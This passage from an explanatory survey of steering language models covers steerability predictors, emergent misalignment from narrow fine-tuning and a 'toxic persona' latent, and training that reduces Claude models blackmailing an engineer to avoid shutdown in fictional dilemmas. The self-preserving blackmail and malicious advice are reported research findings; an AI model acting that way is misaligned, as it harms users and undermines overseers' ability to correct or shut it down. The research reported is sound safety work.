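Whether steering works also depends on how specific the target is. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested personality, sentiment and language style at three levels of specificity. For autonomy, for example, the targets are to express autonomy (the broad aim), to present decisions as one's own (the manner) and to use the phrase "self-authored" (the exact wording). Each target has its own steering vector. As in AxBench, the score combines ratings for the target, relevance and fluency, but it runs from 0 to 4. The table gives averages over the three domains for Gemma 2 9B.

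| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

For exact wording, a difference-in-means vector did no better than not steering the model. The trained vector, also a single dense direction, scored 1.92, so a usable direction existed for many of these targets, but subtracting averages didn't produce it. In Qwen and Llama, the trained vector scored only about 1.0 at this level.

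Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also found in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* that surface features such as emojis and capital letters were the hardest to control. They steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, and had a language model label 1.4 million answers as under-steered, successful or over-steered. Only 11% to 23% of answers were successful, but this average covers every strength they tried, including many that no developer would choose. The range of strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts and somewhat between prompts, so a single setting will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

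A developer can catch some of these failures early. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier on how steering changed the activations during the first few tokens of an answer. It predicted the three outcomes for concepts outside its training data with an average F1 score of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect. The classifier doesn't need a list of the model's features, so it fits the strategy of measuring an intervention's effects and constraining them.

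### Predicting success from the examples

It would take even less effort to predict from the examples alone whether a vector will work. One possible predictor is how far apart the activations with and without the concept lie, but results differ on whether steering works better when they are further apart. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such link across 50 behaviours. The correlation was −0.045, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.32 to 0.24, so they are unlikely to have missed a strong relationship by chance. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, however, report a correlation of 0.76 between separation and steerability.

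| | Bas and Novak | Bhattarai and Alhanai |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 8B | Six, including Llama 3.1 8B |
| Layers | One | Many |
| Targets | 50 behaviours, including formatting and public figures | 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety |
| Separation | Plain difference | Squared distance divided by spread |
| Success | Judge's score for open-ended text | Slope on multiple-choice questions |

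Bhattarai and Alhanai's measure is a signal-to-noise ratio,

S = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations with and without the concept, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances within each group. Dividing by the spread can reverse a ranking. In one dimension, two groups whose averages differ by 4, each with a standard deviation of 4, have S = 16/32 = 0.5. Two groups whose averages differ by only 2, with standard deviations of 0.5, have S = 4/0.5 = 8. Braun and colleagues, who also measured separation relative to spread, had likewise found that it predicts steerability.

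This difference explains part of the conflict. On the personality datasets in Llama 3.1 8B, the squared distance alone had a correlation of −0.03 with steerability, compared with 0.70 for S. But in the Qwen and Gemma models, the correlation for squared distance alone was 0.60 to 0.72. The Llama figure also combines many layers. Activation vectors usually get longer with depth, so distances can grow from layer to layer without any gain in steerability. This can't have affected Bas and Novak's results, because they used one layer.

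Their measures probably matter as well. Bas and Novak scored how strongly the steered text showed a trait rather than how much steering had changed the trait's strength, so a trait the model already showed would score well even if the steering vector had no effect. They also describe separation both as a distance between activations and as a gap between the trait scores of the example answers. If they measured separation by trait scores, they didn't test the geometry of the activations, and the two results don't conflict.

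Bhattarai and Alhanai's test was easier to pass because their examples and test questions had the same format. They also added each vector at its full length, so examples that lie further apart automatically give a bigger push at the same strength. Their result is good evidence that S predicts steering on similar multiple-choice questions. It is still unclear whether S predicts what happens in open-ended text.

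Other predictors are computed from the model instead of the examples. For latents, Khan and colleagues used how crowded the decoder directions were. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied the model's output matrix to activations in earlier layers and measured how often the correct next token ranked first. Across 24 families of simple concepts, the highest accuracy in any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. All the answers were single tokens, so this is another test of steering towards particular words.

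### Entangled features, biased examples or non-linear effects

A shortage of examples can't explain most of the failures. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, Braun found that the differences within individual pairs of examples were more than four times as long as their average, so they mostly pointed in different directions. But averaging 250 pairs shrinks random variation by a factor of about 16. If the individual differences are four times as long as the average, the computed vector should still have a cosine of about 0.97 with the true average. The true average must therefore be a poor direction for many questions.

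Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviours, which may be represented non-linearly. Disagreement between pairs doesn't establish this, because it also arises when every feature is a direction and the paired texts differ in many other features. Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations of this kind by adding known directions together. S had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference-in-means vector matched the true direction, and almost none (−0.01) with the maximum overlap they allowed between features. So a developer can sometimes find the right direction even when features overlap. The artificial activations weren't passed through later layers, so the experiment couldn't reveal side effects.

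It couldn't show the effect of biased examples either, because the other features varied independently of the target. Suppose the formal examples are also legal texts, and formality and legal language each contribute a distance of 1 at right angles. The squared distance is then 2 instead of 1, so S doubles if the spread stays the same, but the vector's cosine with formality falls from 1 to 0.71. A developer who picks the best-separated examples may therefore pick the most biased ones.

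Non-linear effects must play some part in the multiple-choice tests. To strengthen a behaviour, the same vector has to favour A on some questions and B on others, depending on which answer shows the behaviour. If the later layers responded to the vector identically every time, it would always favour the same letter, helping on half of the questions and doing harm on the other half. Tan and colleagues saw something close to this for the least reliable behaviours. Even a vector that represented only the intended behaviour would need later layers to connect it with the answer that shows that behaviour, so disentangling the features could remove some failures but not this one.

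Billa found a different failure that may involve non-linearity. Difference-in-means steering had no effect in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, though it worked in later layers. A small neural network could recover factual answers from the middle-layer activations, but the model's output matrix could not. Billa suggests that SAE latents might succeed in the middle layers, but steering with a latent also adds a vector, so it isn't obvious why that would work better.

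### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning doesn't separate features, and it can have broad side effects, as it did when the training data contained bad medical advice. Jan Betley and co-authors discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

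Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on wrong advice in eight subjects, from law to car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme when asked how to make money quickly.

To find the cause, they compared the strengths of 2.1 million SAE latents before and after fine-tuning, then steered with each of the 1,000 that had risen most. The most influential latent, which they call the toxic persona, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They propose that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. Training that rewards wrong advice about cars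 strengthens a bad character because that makes such advice more likely, but the same character also recommends robbing banks.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents in four open models. Steering with a single latent made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for the latents' origins and found stories about villains and domination.

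The toxic persona latent is some of the best evidence for the value of a disentangled description. It represents a character that connects insecure code with bank robbery, which otherwise look unrelated, and few people would have put that character on a list of concepts to protect. The latent also became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while behavioural tests found misalignment only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But Wang and colleagues at OpenAI already had prompts that brought out the misbehaviour, and needed them to check which latents caused it.

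However, a character combines many behaviours, so steering with its latent changes them together. Turning up the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while turning up a latent for satire did increase factual errors.

Ordinary training removed most of the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, without requiring any knowledge of its features. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same number of examples of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, although further training on health advice left the model more likely to write insecure code than training on secure code did. Separate features did help to explain the problem and detect it early.

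### Training on reasons

Broad generalisation can also help developers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three such tests.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
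|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

In the last row, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the tests the model itself has to act. Training on advice used a twenty-eighth as much text to match the best result from training on dilemmas similar to the tests, and did better on a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour. The result also depended on Claude rewriting each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%. Training on documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

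Training on situations close to the test can hide failures in other situations, just as an average can. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Other differences between the two models may have contributed.

Kutasov and colleagues did not disentangle any features, and their training still carried over to situations quite unlike the training examples. This is evidence against the view that controlling a model in new situations always requires disentanglement. Their method may even depend on entanglement. Training on advice reduced blackmail, which would not have happened if nothing inside the model connected the advice it gives with the way it acts. Similarly, training on insecure code would not have led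 a model to advise robbing a bank if the two were unconnected inside it.

But less blackmail is not evidence that the training was selective, since training that changes a model's whole character could change many other behaviours. The results are also hard to predict. Kutasov and colleagues found their best data by trying many versions, and Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly. Developers can use the connections between behaviours without separating them, but they have to test which behaviours a given set of examples will strengthen.
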